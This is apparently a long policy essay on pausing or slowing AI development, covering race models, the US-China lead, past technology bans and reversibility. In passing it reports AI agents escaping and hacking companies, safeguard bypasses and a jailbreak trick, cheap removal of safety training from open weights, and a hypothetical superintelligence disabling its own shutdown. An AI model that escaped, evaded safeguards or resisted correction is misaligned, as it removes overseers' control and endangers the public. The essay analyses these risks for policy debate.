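Some of the background risk comes from AI itself. Terrorists might use more capable models to design a virus, for example, and a pause would deny them those models. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, and 0.04 percentage points of that come from the misuse of AI more capable than today's. During a pause, the remaining risk would be 0.06% a year, or about 0.6% over ten years instead of 1%. It would also be a mistake to count a pandemic that AI made possible among the background dangers that AI would prevent.

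However, a pause doesn't remove existing AI systems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to AI itself. If developers move more slowly, the world spends longer with each generation of models, and any of those models might cause a catastrophe.

Gan estimates how much this could matter in a scenario where companies take 18 months to get from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. He uses a judgement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the chance of losing control of AI in that time is 75%. If safety research achieves nothing, he estimates that limiting the computing power companies use to build better models, so that the same progress takes 30 months, would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

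A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even though researchers learn nothing from it. This is because the early models are relatively safe, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so companies later spend less time with the more dangerous models. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. But Gan assumes that rapid progress is no more dangerous per step than slow progress. If it is more dangerous, the rapid progress after an early pause could cancel the gain. When safety research does work, limits on computing power lower the risk by 15 to 71 points in the versions of the scenario he tried.

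The other reply to the fear of stagnation is that people can slow AI without stopping economic growth. An economy that grows by 2% a year without more advanced AI will be about 22% larger after a ten-year pause, and its government will have more to spend on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering viruses may reduce the danger from pandemics more than changing the speed of all research would. If a government used a pause to build better systems for detecting new diseases, and this halved the background risk, ten years of waiting would expose people to half as much danger from sources other than AI.

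This reply is weaker if AI would otherwise have supplied most of the growth and discovered most of the protections. It is most convincing for a pause of a few years, because after a century a shrinking population might be unable to keep its research going without AI.

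## Would slowing down hand the lead to less careful developers for good?

Another objection to slowing down is that a less careful rival might take the lead and keep it. The argument has four steps:

1. A careful developer slows down.
2. A less careful rival does not.
3. The rival is the first to build an AI powerful enough to give it a decisive advantage.
4. The rival's advantage becomes permanent.

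Only the fourth step, that the rival's advantage lasts, makes the loss irreversible, since companies and countries often lose a technological lead and regain it later. The argument also needs all the steps to hold. Suppose that, if the careful developer slows down, there is a 70% chance that the rival keeps going, a 40% chance that it then gets there first, and a 50% chance that its advantage then lasts. The chance of a permanent loss is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 14%. If the rival had a 5% chance of winning permanently without the slowdown, the slowdown adds only 9 percentage points.

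### Who makes the argument

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the countries with the most capable AI will set the rules for it. Anthropic wants those countries to be democracies rather than China under the Communist Party. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could do that work instead. Anthropic also expects a close race to make companies skip safety checks and governments avoid regulation.

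Politicians put the argument more simply. President Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins" in September 2026 while rejecting calls for a slowdown (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

Trump was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had just asked AI companies to slow down together and said that one company acting alone would not be enough. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, answered that a worried company should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

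Whether Sacks is right depends on who the rivals are. If one American company slows down, other American companies with similar chips and staff can soon overtake it. If the US government slows all of them down, the nearest rivals are Chinese. If every country that could build superintelligence slows down, nobody can take the lead except by cheating.

The argument also assumes that the rival is less careful, and Anthropic offers some evidence that this is true of China. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these tests measure how easily criminals can misuse a model, not whether its developer can control it, and the AI agents that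 escaped and hacked other companies in July 2026 were American.

### Would a rival keep racing?

Economists and philosophers have studied the second step with simple models of a race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams that each decide once how much safety to give up for speed. Each team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

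The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. Let *e*, for enmity, be 0 if a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely, and 1 if it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. It won't bother if it would do at least as well by letting the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. So the leader can safely choose any level up to

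*s* = Δ/*e*,

or 1 if that is lower. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's AI has a 40% chance of being safe. If each team hates the thought of losing as much as disaster, the chance falls to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can increase the danger. To their surprise, so does giving teams more information about each other's skill.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share a given pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though success would on average do them more harm than good. This is because a company that dropped out would still suffer in any disaster and would lose its chance of winning.

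In the same model, if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. Regulation could make that commitment convincing, which is one reason a company might ask the government for it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Remarks by some of the people leading AI companies also count against that view. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Assuming they meant it, each would slow down if he trusted the others to do the same.

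In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when such trust is possible. In their model, two companies develop AI, and each can change speed at any time and see what the other does. Safety research advances at a steady fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. Whenever the more advanced AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's improves.

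If the companies race instead of keeping to the pace of safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one of them speeds up, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α. Suppose that α is 20% a year, β is 10% a year, safety research advances half as fast as the companies could, and the yearly risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety. Then the outcome depends on that risk as follows:

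- below 5%, the companies race;
- between 5% and 10%, they may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other;
- above 10%, all-out racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

These thresholds depend on the companies' profits and the speed of safety research, but not on the harm to anyone else. A company that ignored everyone else's deaths would race at risks that the public would never accept. In the middle range, slowing down together also fails if companies can hide new models for too long, since a company that cheated could build a large lead before the other noticed. So information helps in this model, but it did harm in the 2016 model, where each team chose only once and couldn't react to the others' choices.

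In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider companies that are unsure whether their rival is rational. If each company thinks the other may well be irrational and never stop, both keep going until disaster is certain. If they trust each other more, both may stop early. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

These models show that a rival won't necessarily keep racing, but that result depends on both sides believing the danger is high. In September 2026 Trump called the companies' warnings "a hoax". A government that sees little risk will act like the companies in the lowest range, even if the true risk is much higher.

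*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race made more unsafe choices when they fell behind. This complicates Anthropic's case for a commanding lead, which gives the leader room to be careful but may also make the follower more reckless.

### How long is the lead?

The third step depends on how far ahead the careful developer is. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published soon after the employees' statement of July 2026, estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months. In May, Anthropic estimated the lead to be "at least several months", though it acknowledged that estimates of the current lead are uncertain. It thought the United States could extend the lead to 12–24 months by further limiting China's access to advanced chips.

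If a rival always advances at the same speed, a developer with a six-month lead can pause for six months before the rival catches up. Going at half speed instead would make the lead last a year, but the developer would make only six months' progress in that time, so the total delay would still be six months.

But Chinese companies probably wouldn't advance at the same speed if American companies stopped. Some of their progress comes from methods that American companies discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The AI Futures Project therefore estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the American lead is six months, this means China would advance at half its usual speed. The table applies both assumptions, usual speed and half speed, to each estimate.

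| Estimate | Lead | Possible delay if the rival keeps its speed | Possible delay if its speed halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, low | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| AI Futures Project, high | 8 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Anthropic, with tighter chip controls | 12–24 months | 12–24 months | 24–48 months |

These are upper limits, because a leader that waited until the last day would need time to restart its research. They also show only when the two sides would be level. Once a follower reaches the front, it has nobody left to copy, so to pull ahead it would have to make its own discoveries with its own chips.

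China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that the chips made in 2026 by China's Huawei will have 4% of the total computing power of those made by America's Nvidia. This gap can't be converted directly into a lead in months, because Chinese developers also obtain American chips and better methods may need fewer chips. But it suggests that China would find it harder to pull ahead than to draw level. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor the government could control.

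Copying also weakens the case for going faster. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments. If the companies raced to build superhuman AI, Chinese spies might steal it almost at once. A slowdown that gave them time to improve their security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered most. This is plausible but uncertain, because the companies would have to use the time well, and nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on copying.

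The value of a short delay depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, Gan assumes that the danger halves about every 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety. A three-month delay would then halve the danger once, and a year's delay would halve it about four times. He finds that a company allowed a year's delay could cut the chance of losing control from 75% to 8%, provided safety research is productive enough. The company would do only safety research at first. As its supply of chips grew, it could resume AI development at the original pace with a smaller share of them and use the rest for safety research.

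### Would the winner's advantage last?

The fourth step has the least evidence, because nobody has ever had a superintelligence. Supporters of the argument expect AI to speed up AI research, so a lead of a few months could grow into an overwhelming one. Anthropic adds that a government could start using some new military abilities within weeks.

Yet Anthropic also expects the contest to continue, with no point at which one side has won for good. If that is right, losing the lead would be harmful but reversible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise finds it far from obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges the assumption that new abilities turn into power almost immediately. A better submarine design, for example, doesn't help a navy until a shipyard has built the submarine.

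If the winner's advantage would be permanent, losing the race is more frightening, but the race is also more dangerous, even for the side that is ahead. A government that expected to lose everything might sabotage its rival's data centres or start a war first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, made a similar point on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, saying that China and Russia might fear that an American superintelligence could overthrow their governments.

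An American victory in the AI race could also leave other people permanently worse off. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a US government project to win the race might end in an authoritarian seizure of power.

### Could every country slow down together?

If all the leading countries slowed down equally, their relative positions would stay the same. A joint slowdown could also last longer than one country's alone. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States can gain about a year by itself, but that an international deal could gain years or even decades. Its plan, *AI 2040*, calls for a slowdown that each country can verify, with companies sharing everything about their work except model weights, according to Axios' *First look*.

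But keeping relative positions the same is a problem for whoever is behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States may have to threaten China's trade to get an agreement. Chinese experts quoted by Qi already see both sides of the American debate as trying to hold China back. China would more readily accept terms that let it catch up, but the United States would then have to give up the lead it wants to protect.

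Cheating is the other main difficulty. Anthropic warned in a June 2026 report that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Countries took decades to build the trust and inspections behind nuclear treaties. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI.

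An agreement can still work when cheating is possible, as long as inspectors find a secret project before it gets too far ahead. Suppose a country hides 10% of its chips and trains models on them for six months before inspectors find out. Gan assumes research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the secret project would move at about 32% of full speed. It would gain roughly two months' progress, and the other countries could then end the agreement and start racing again.

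Two months might still be decisive if AI were improving extremely fast. Cheating could also become more tempting if countries can legally keep building chips during a long slowdown, because anyone who breaks the agreement can use those chips to advance very quickly. Inspectors would therefore have to track idle chips as well as those in use.

Countries don't have to settle all this before anyone slows down. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he now thinks strict American rules would make a deal with China more likely, because the United States would already be doing what it asked of others. If China refused, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. A company that slows down alone can also speed up again, but it has much less time before it loses its lead.

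### What if nobody could control it?

If a government builds a superintelligence it can't control, it gains nothing by having built it first, and it matters much less which country did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses that humanity as a whole could lose control, in addition to the chance that the United States loses to a rival.

Slowing down is therefore a choice between two ways of losing. In the AI Futures Project's example, careful regulation would reduce the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to 40% with the United States still ahead. Let *h* be the probability that the slowdown lets a rival win instead, and suppose that a rival's victory would be worth nothing at all. Slowing down is better if

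0.60 × (1 − *h*) > 0.25,

which means that *h* must be below about 58%. This even assumes that the United States would certainly win if it raced.

The answer is very different for someone who thinks AI is much safer. If full speed carried a 5% risk and the slowdown reduced it to 2%, *h* would have to be below about 3% for slowing down to be worthwhile. People who expect developers to keep control therefore have much more reason to fear losing the lead than people who expect a takeover.

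The comparison is less reassuring if extra time wouldn't reduce the risk. If the risk were 99% at full speed and still 99% after a year's delay, the United States would gain nothing by slowing down alone, and almost nothing by winning.

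## Can a pause or a regulation be undone when AI development cannot?

People who support a pause usually assume that someone can end it. This is nearly always true in law, because a government can repeal its rules and a company can restart its training runs. In practice, some restrictions last weeks and others last half a century. Some steps in AI development are also much harder to reverse than others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

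### How restrictions on AI have ended

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. It relied on export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the ban the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

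The government lifted the controls after 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide.

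The officials complained about one specific fault, which Anthropic could fix. Anthropic also had strong reasons to settle the matter quickly. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Keven Knight, who runs a cybersecurity firm, speculated that the government was in a hurry too, because Chinese developers were catching up.

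Lifting the controls did not fully restore the earlier situation. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests than before. Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck told ITPro that customers were now wary of relying on models that could suddenly disappear. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

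OpenAI's pauses were just as short. In August 2026 it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at practice tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then, and many smaller jobs could not restart until they met new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

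Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the August improvements proved insufficient. After another model got onto the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all training and testing of its most capable models. Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then test the system further by attacking it, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with a lasting ban on internet access during frontier training.

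Italy's data protection authority had set similar conditions three years earlier. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority then listed the changes it wanted, including clearer privacy notices and a check on users' ages. OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service on 28 April.

Governments have also abandoned or postponed rules that had no expiry date. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as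 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

So far, AI rules have been more likely to disappear early than to outlast their purpose. But none of these measures stopped a whole country from training more powerful models. The actual pauses each affected one company, lasted less than five weeks and concerned a fault that engineers could fix. A long worldwide pause would have to last until researchers solved alignment, and nobody knows how to break that problem down into a list of fixes.

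### Older pauses and bans

Other technologies provide longer examples.

| Restriction | Began | Ended | What happened afterwards, or why it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | February 1975 | Safety rules that depended on the risk |
| Scientists' pause on making bird flu spread more easily | January 2012 | January 2013 | Work resumed where governments had agreed safety rules |
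| US funding pause on some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | December 2017 | Expert review of risky projects |
| EU halt to approvals of new genetically modified crops | 1998 | 2004 | Many countries still banned farmers from growing them |
| US ban on civil supersonic flight over land | 1973 | President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025 | Quieter aircraft could not qualify for an exemption |
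| California's ban on new nuclear power stations | 1976 | No end date | It depends on a way to dispose of nuclear waste |

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until an international meeting could discuss them. That meeting, held at Asilomar in California the following February, gave the moratorium a natural end. Those present agreed that most of the work could go ahead in laboratories secure enough for the risk, though they still ruled out a few experiments. The scientists who had paused wanted to do the research, so they had a strong reason to agree on rules.

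The bird flu researchers planned to pause their work for 60 days but resumed it after about a year. The US funding pause covered gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The government had tied the pause to a review of the risks, and it restored funding once it had a new system for vetting projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for the most dangerous work of this kind, so lifting a restriction can be temporary too.

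California's law also contains a test, but companies that want to build reactors can't pass it by themselves. The federal government must first approve a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently, and fifty years after the law passed, it still hadn't approved one. Wisconsin passed a similar law in 1983 and repealed it in 2016, but no company built a new reactor there in the following decade.

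The supersonic rule set no test that a quieter aircraft could pass, because it limited speed rather than noise. There was also little American industry to object, because Congress had stopped funding the country's supersonic airliner in 1971. The politics changed when new companies, such as Boom Supersonic, wanted to sell supersonic aircraft.

The European halt on genetically modified crops formally ended after pressure from importers and a trade complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina. But in 2015 more than half of the EU's member states chose to ban farmers from growing them. European farmers still grow only one commercially, a type of maize that the EU approved in 1998. Ending the halt did not change the public's hostility to the crops.

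In these examples, restrictions ended sooner when they had an end date or an achievable test, and when an organised group wanted them lifted. That doesn't prove that adding an end date to a pause would make it end. People may agree to an end date only when they aren't very worried, and their mild worry would then explain both the date and the quick ending.

The number of pauses that ended within a month is also very weak evidence about a pause that has already lasted five years. Suppose that 80% of restrictions are easy to lift, and half of those still in force end each year. The other 20% are hard to lift, and only 2% of those still in force end each year. A new restriction then has a 20% chance of being hard to lift, but if it is still in force after five years, the chance is about 88%.

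An AI pause would probably have more organised opponents than the ban on supersonic flight did. If it stopped only the training of more powerful models, AI companies could keep selling their existing ones, so they would still have the money and the motive to lobby. A ban that closed their data centres might gradually remove the people most likely to campaign against it.

Its test could be as hard to pass as California's, though. The signers of the late-2025 open letter wanted broad scientific agreement first, and a determined minority of scientists could block that for decades. But if researchers still can't control superintelligence after thirty years, a pause that remains in force is serving its purpose. Its persistence is objectionable only if it continues after the technology is safe enough.

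### Why might a temporary pause become permanent?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs gave a general reason to distrust temporary powers. He argued that the American government grows during wars and economic crises, then shrinks, but not to its earlier size. By then, officials have new agencies to defend, some groups depend on those agencies, and the public is used to the arrangement. For example, the United States still takes income tax directly from workers' pay, which it began doing in 1943 to help fund the war.

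Higgs's ratchet argument predicts that some emergency measures will outlast a crisis, but not that all of them will. The aftermath of the Fable controls fits this fairly well, since the ban ended but officials kept their earlier access to new models. Inspectors and a system for tracking chips might likewise remain after a long AI pause, even if companies were free to train models again. Bostrom fears that a control system strong enough to enforce a pause could move the world towards totalitarianism.

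However, governments tend to keep powers that are useful to them, as the wartime tax was. An AI pause would reduce their tax revenue and perhaps their military strength. The American ban on alcohol is a closer comparison because it also reduced tax revenue. Its supporters put it in the Constitution, where it was very hard to repeal, but it lasted less than 14 years. It was repealed in 1933, partly because the government badly needed the taxes on alcohol during the Depression.

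Bostrom suggests that a pause could also last indefinitely because people keep putting off its end. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water but hesitates at the edge. The cold is immediate and the pleasure comes later, so the swimmer always prefers to wait another minute.

Officials could behave in the same way. Suppose lifting a pause would cause 10 units of harm in the year they lift it and 15 units of benefit the year after, and officials give half weight to anything beyond the current year. When they consider lifting it now, they weigh a harm of 10 against a benefit of 7.5, so they refuse. When they consider lifting it next year, both the harm and the benefit are in the future, so they weigh 5 against 7.5 and promise to lift it then. When next year comes, they face the original comparison and refuse again.

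Delay could become endless even if no individual was inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they would benefit from waiting a few decades. After those decades, a new group of fairly young and healthy people would have replaced them, with the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, since someone would eventually go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide freedom to choose the date.

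Whether a pause is likely to become permanent therefore depends on who imposes it. Bostrom considers three kinds:

- A leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, unless the rival agrees to stop too.
- One government imposes a moratorium. It can last longer, especially if it results from a popular campaign that makes the very idea of superintelligence shameful. A pause that officials adopt for practical reasons is easier to end.
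- Countries agree on a worldwide prohibition and enforce it strictly. This is the most likely to become permanent.

OpenAI's pauses were of the first kind, so their quick end is not evidence about the third kind. But treaties sometimes end. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit defences against ballistic missiles, and either could leave with six months' notice. The United States left in 2002. A treaty on AI could include a similar clause, but members who can leave easily give each other less protection.

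The value of waiting depends partly on how likely a pause is to stay in place too long, but the historical cases are too few and too different from one another to estimate that probability. Most of those restrictions do not seem to be permanent. A more realistic fear is a ban that ends decades too late, after many of the people who might have benefited have died.

### What can people undo in AI development?

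The British scholar David Collingridge described the opposite difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is an example. American companies began selling it in 1923, and some doctors warned at once that lead was poisonous. By the time the evidence of widespread harm was overwhelming, car makers had designed engines around it and refineries had invested in producing it. The United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Reversing the decision took almost a century and could not undo the harm to people who had already breathed the lead.

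The dilemma applies to restrictions as well. At the start of an AI pause, nobody knows which discoveries it will prevent. If its harms become clear after twenty years, the researchers may have moved to other work by then. This is a reason to collect evidence about a pause's effects from the beginning. But the two cases aren't equal, because nobody could change course after an AI catastrophe.

Short of such a disaster, how much people can undo depends on what a developer has done. A hosted model is the easiest to withdraw because it runs on computers that the developer controls. Anthropic removed Fable 5 from every customer at once. It could also add the new filter to every copy in use, because it ran all of them. The model had been on sale for only three days, and older Claude models remained available as substitutes. Even so, Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might face interruptions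 if their systems automatically switched to the newest model.

An AI system is harder to withdraw once people depend on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were attached to GPT-4o and protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT the following February. Those users could switch to another chatbot, but an employer that had dismissed the staff who once did an AI's work would have no such easy alternative.

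Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove abilities that other models share. When Anthropic tested the technique in Amazon's report, it found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the finding is right, the particular ability that had alarmed officials was still available in other models after the June controls.

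Published weights are much harder to take back, and someone can publish them without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. Safety training doesn't solve the problem either, because people who have the weights can remove it. Gade, Lermen and colleagues did this to one of Meta's later models for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023).

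The harm from a model can be temporary even when copies of it are permanent. A model that finds flaws in this year's software may be of little use to criminals once companies have fixed those flaws. Instructions for making a virus would stay dangerous for longer, since people can't update their bodies like software. An AI that copied its own weights out of a laboratory would be worse still, because its developer would lose control of it and it could act to avoid deletion.

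Knowledge of methods is also hard to withdraw, because no government can make researchers forget what they have learned. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, but kept most of the details secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published a description of its training. Just knowing that an approach works can save a rival a great deal of effort.

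Knowledge can fade, though, if nobody uses it. American engineers made a secret material called Fogbank for nuclear warheads until 1989. When the government needed more about a decade later, the factory was gone, few experienced staff remained, and engineers spent years learning to make it again. Sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that a world that stopped making nuclear weapons could partly "uninvent" them, because so much of weapons design depends on practical experience. AI developers record more of their knowledge in code and published papers, so it would probably last longer.

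A pause can stop the next step in AI development but can't undo earlier ones. Each newly published method makes a later pause harder to enforce, because more people can continue development without the leading companies. That supports pausing early. But research done now may show how to make AI safe, and researchers can't publish only the helpful methods because they don't know in advance which ones those are.

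### What happens when a pause ends?

Ending a pause may be dangerous. While developers wait, chip makers might keep making faster chips and researchers might keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Developers could then use several years of improvements at once. People call such a stock of unused improvements an overhang. Bostrom fears that an overhang would lead to an explosive advance, which would be riskier than steady progress, and that the world would not have had the chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

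Suppose the supply of AI chips doubles every year, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. Together these make developers' effective computing power grow fourfold a year. After a two-year pause, they could go straight to a model trained with

4 × 4 = 16

times as much effective computing power as the last one. Without the pause they would have reached the same level in the same two years, but with several models in between. So the pause does not give the world a more powerful AI than it would otherwise have had by that date. The danger is that nobody has studied the intermediate models, any of which might have revealed a problem while it was still small.

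The jump would probably be smaller than this. Investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could use them to train better models, and researchers would find it harder to improve methods that they couldn't test at full scale. If the chip supply grew by only 50% a year and methods improved by 20%, effective computing power would grow 1.8-fold a year, and the jump after two years would be about threefold. Safety researchers would also have had two years to prepare for it, though with only the older models to study.

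A government could prevent the jump by lifting the limit gradually. In the first example, it could let developers double their effective computing power every six months, the same pace as before the pause. AI would then stay two years behind where it would have been without the pause. Companies would press the government to let them go faster, and those with large stocks of idle chips would have the most to gain.

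A very long pause might also end because better methods let people develop AI with too few chips for governments to control. Suppose these methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. After ten years, 15 halvings would have reduced it by a factor of about 33,000, so a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about three. Methods probably wouldn't improve that fast during a pause, for the reason already given, but much slower improvement would eventually cause the same problem. Bostrom mentions the extreme case in which people could run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

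A ban that covers only large training runs may not be permanent, because it may become useless as methods improve. Governments could then keep it effective only by also restricting research and ordinary computers. Those wider restrictions would be more likely to last and harder to live with. A pause of a few years can avoid both problems more easily than one of several decades.

Some losses from a pause could take longer to repair than the pause itself. The American nuclear industry started almost no new reactors for about three decades from the late 1970s. When a company in Georgia then built two, they opened around seven years late and cost more than twice as much as planned, partly because few builders and suppliers had recent experience. An AI company that restarted after thirty years might have similar trouble.

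After a pause, public trust may take longer to recover than engineering skill. Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too early and seems to have achieved nothing, people may refuse another one when they need it. A government that pauses AI development now might therefore regain the ability to build AI within months but be unable to persuade anyone to pause again.

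## Are errors of caution easier to correct than errors of haste?

The power to lift a pause is not enough to correct a mistaken one, because officials would also have to notice the mistake. Correcting any error takes three things:

- someone must be left to correct it;
- people must get a signal that they have made it;
- they must have the power and the will to act.

The case for caution is strongest on survival. It is weaker on signals, because the victims of delay are often invisible.

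### Who is left to try again?

People can end a needless pause, but they can't undo extinction or a permanent loss of control. Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case for a ban on this difference. They argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default if anyone builds it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In passages collected in Goodreads' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Quotes*, they contrast launching a rocket carrying all of humanity with engineering failures that sometimes waste only time and money, or kill only the engineer or willing volunteers.

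Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that a plan for fixing mistakes later can itself fail. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept new software by radio, so they could repair some faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates. Similarly, a flawed superintelligence might disable the means its developer planned to use to retrain it or switch it off.

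Having only one try doesn't make failure likely. Yudkowsky's other examples include France in 1940, which lost the war before it could improve its defences. One commenter replied that Germany also had only one try, and won. The chance of failure depends on how hard it is to control a superintelligence, which we can't infer from irreversibility.

Another commenter objected that we also get only one try at banning AI. That seems true only in some cases. Governments can tighten a ban that proves too weak, unless someone has already used the gap to build an AI that nobody can control. They can also relax a ban that proves too strict, though some past restrictions on technology lasted for decades.

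Humanity may also need to succeed more than once. Suppose the first superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and each later one is half as dangerous as the one before. Humanity then has about an 81% chance of surviving them all. But if the risk falls more slowly, from 1/10 to 1/11 to 1/12 and so on, the chance of surviving the first hundred is only

9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × … × 108/109 = 9/109,

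or about 8%, and it keeps falling towards zero. One good result would therefore not show that the danger had passed, unless the first system could make the later ones safe.

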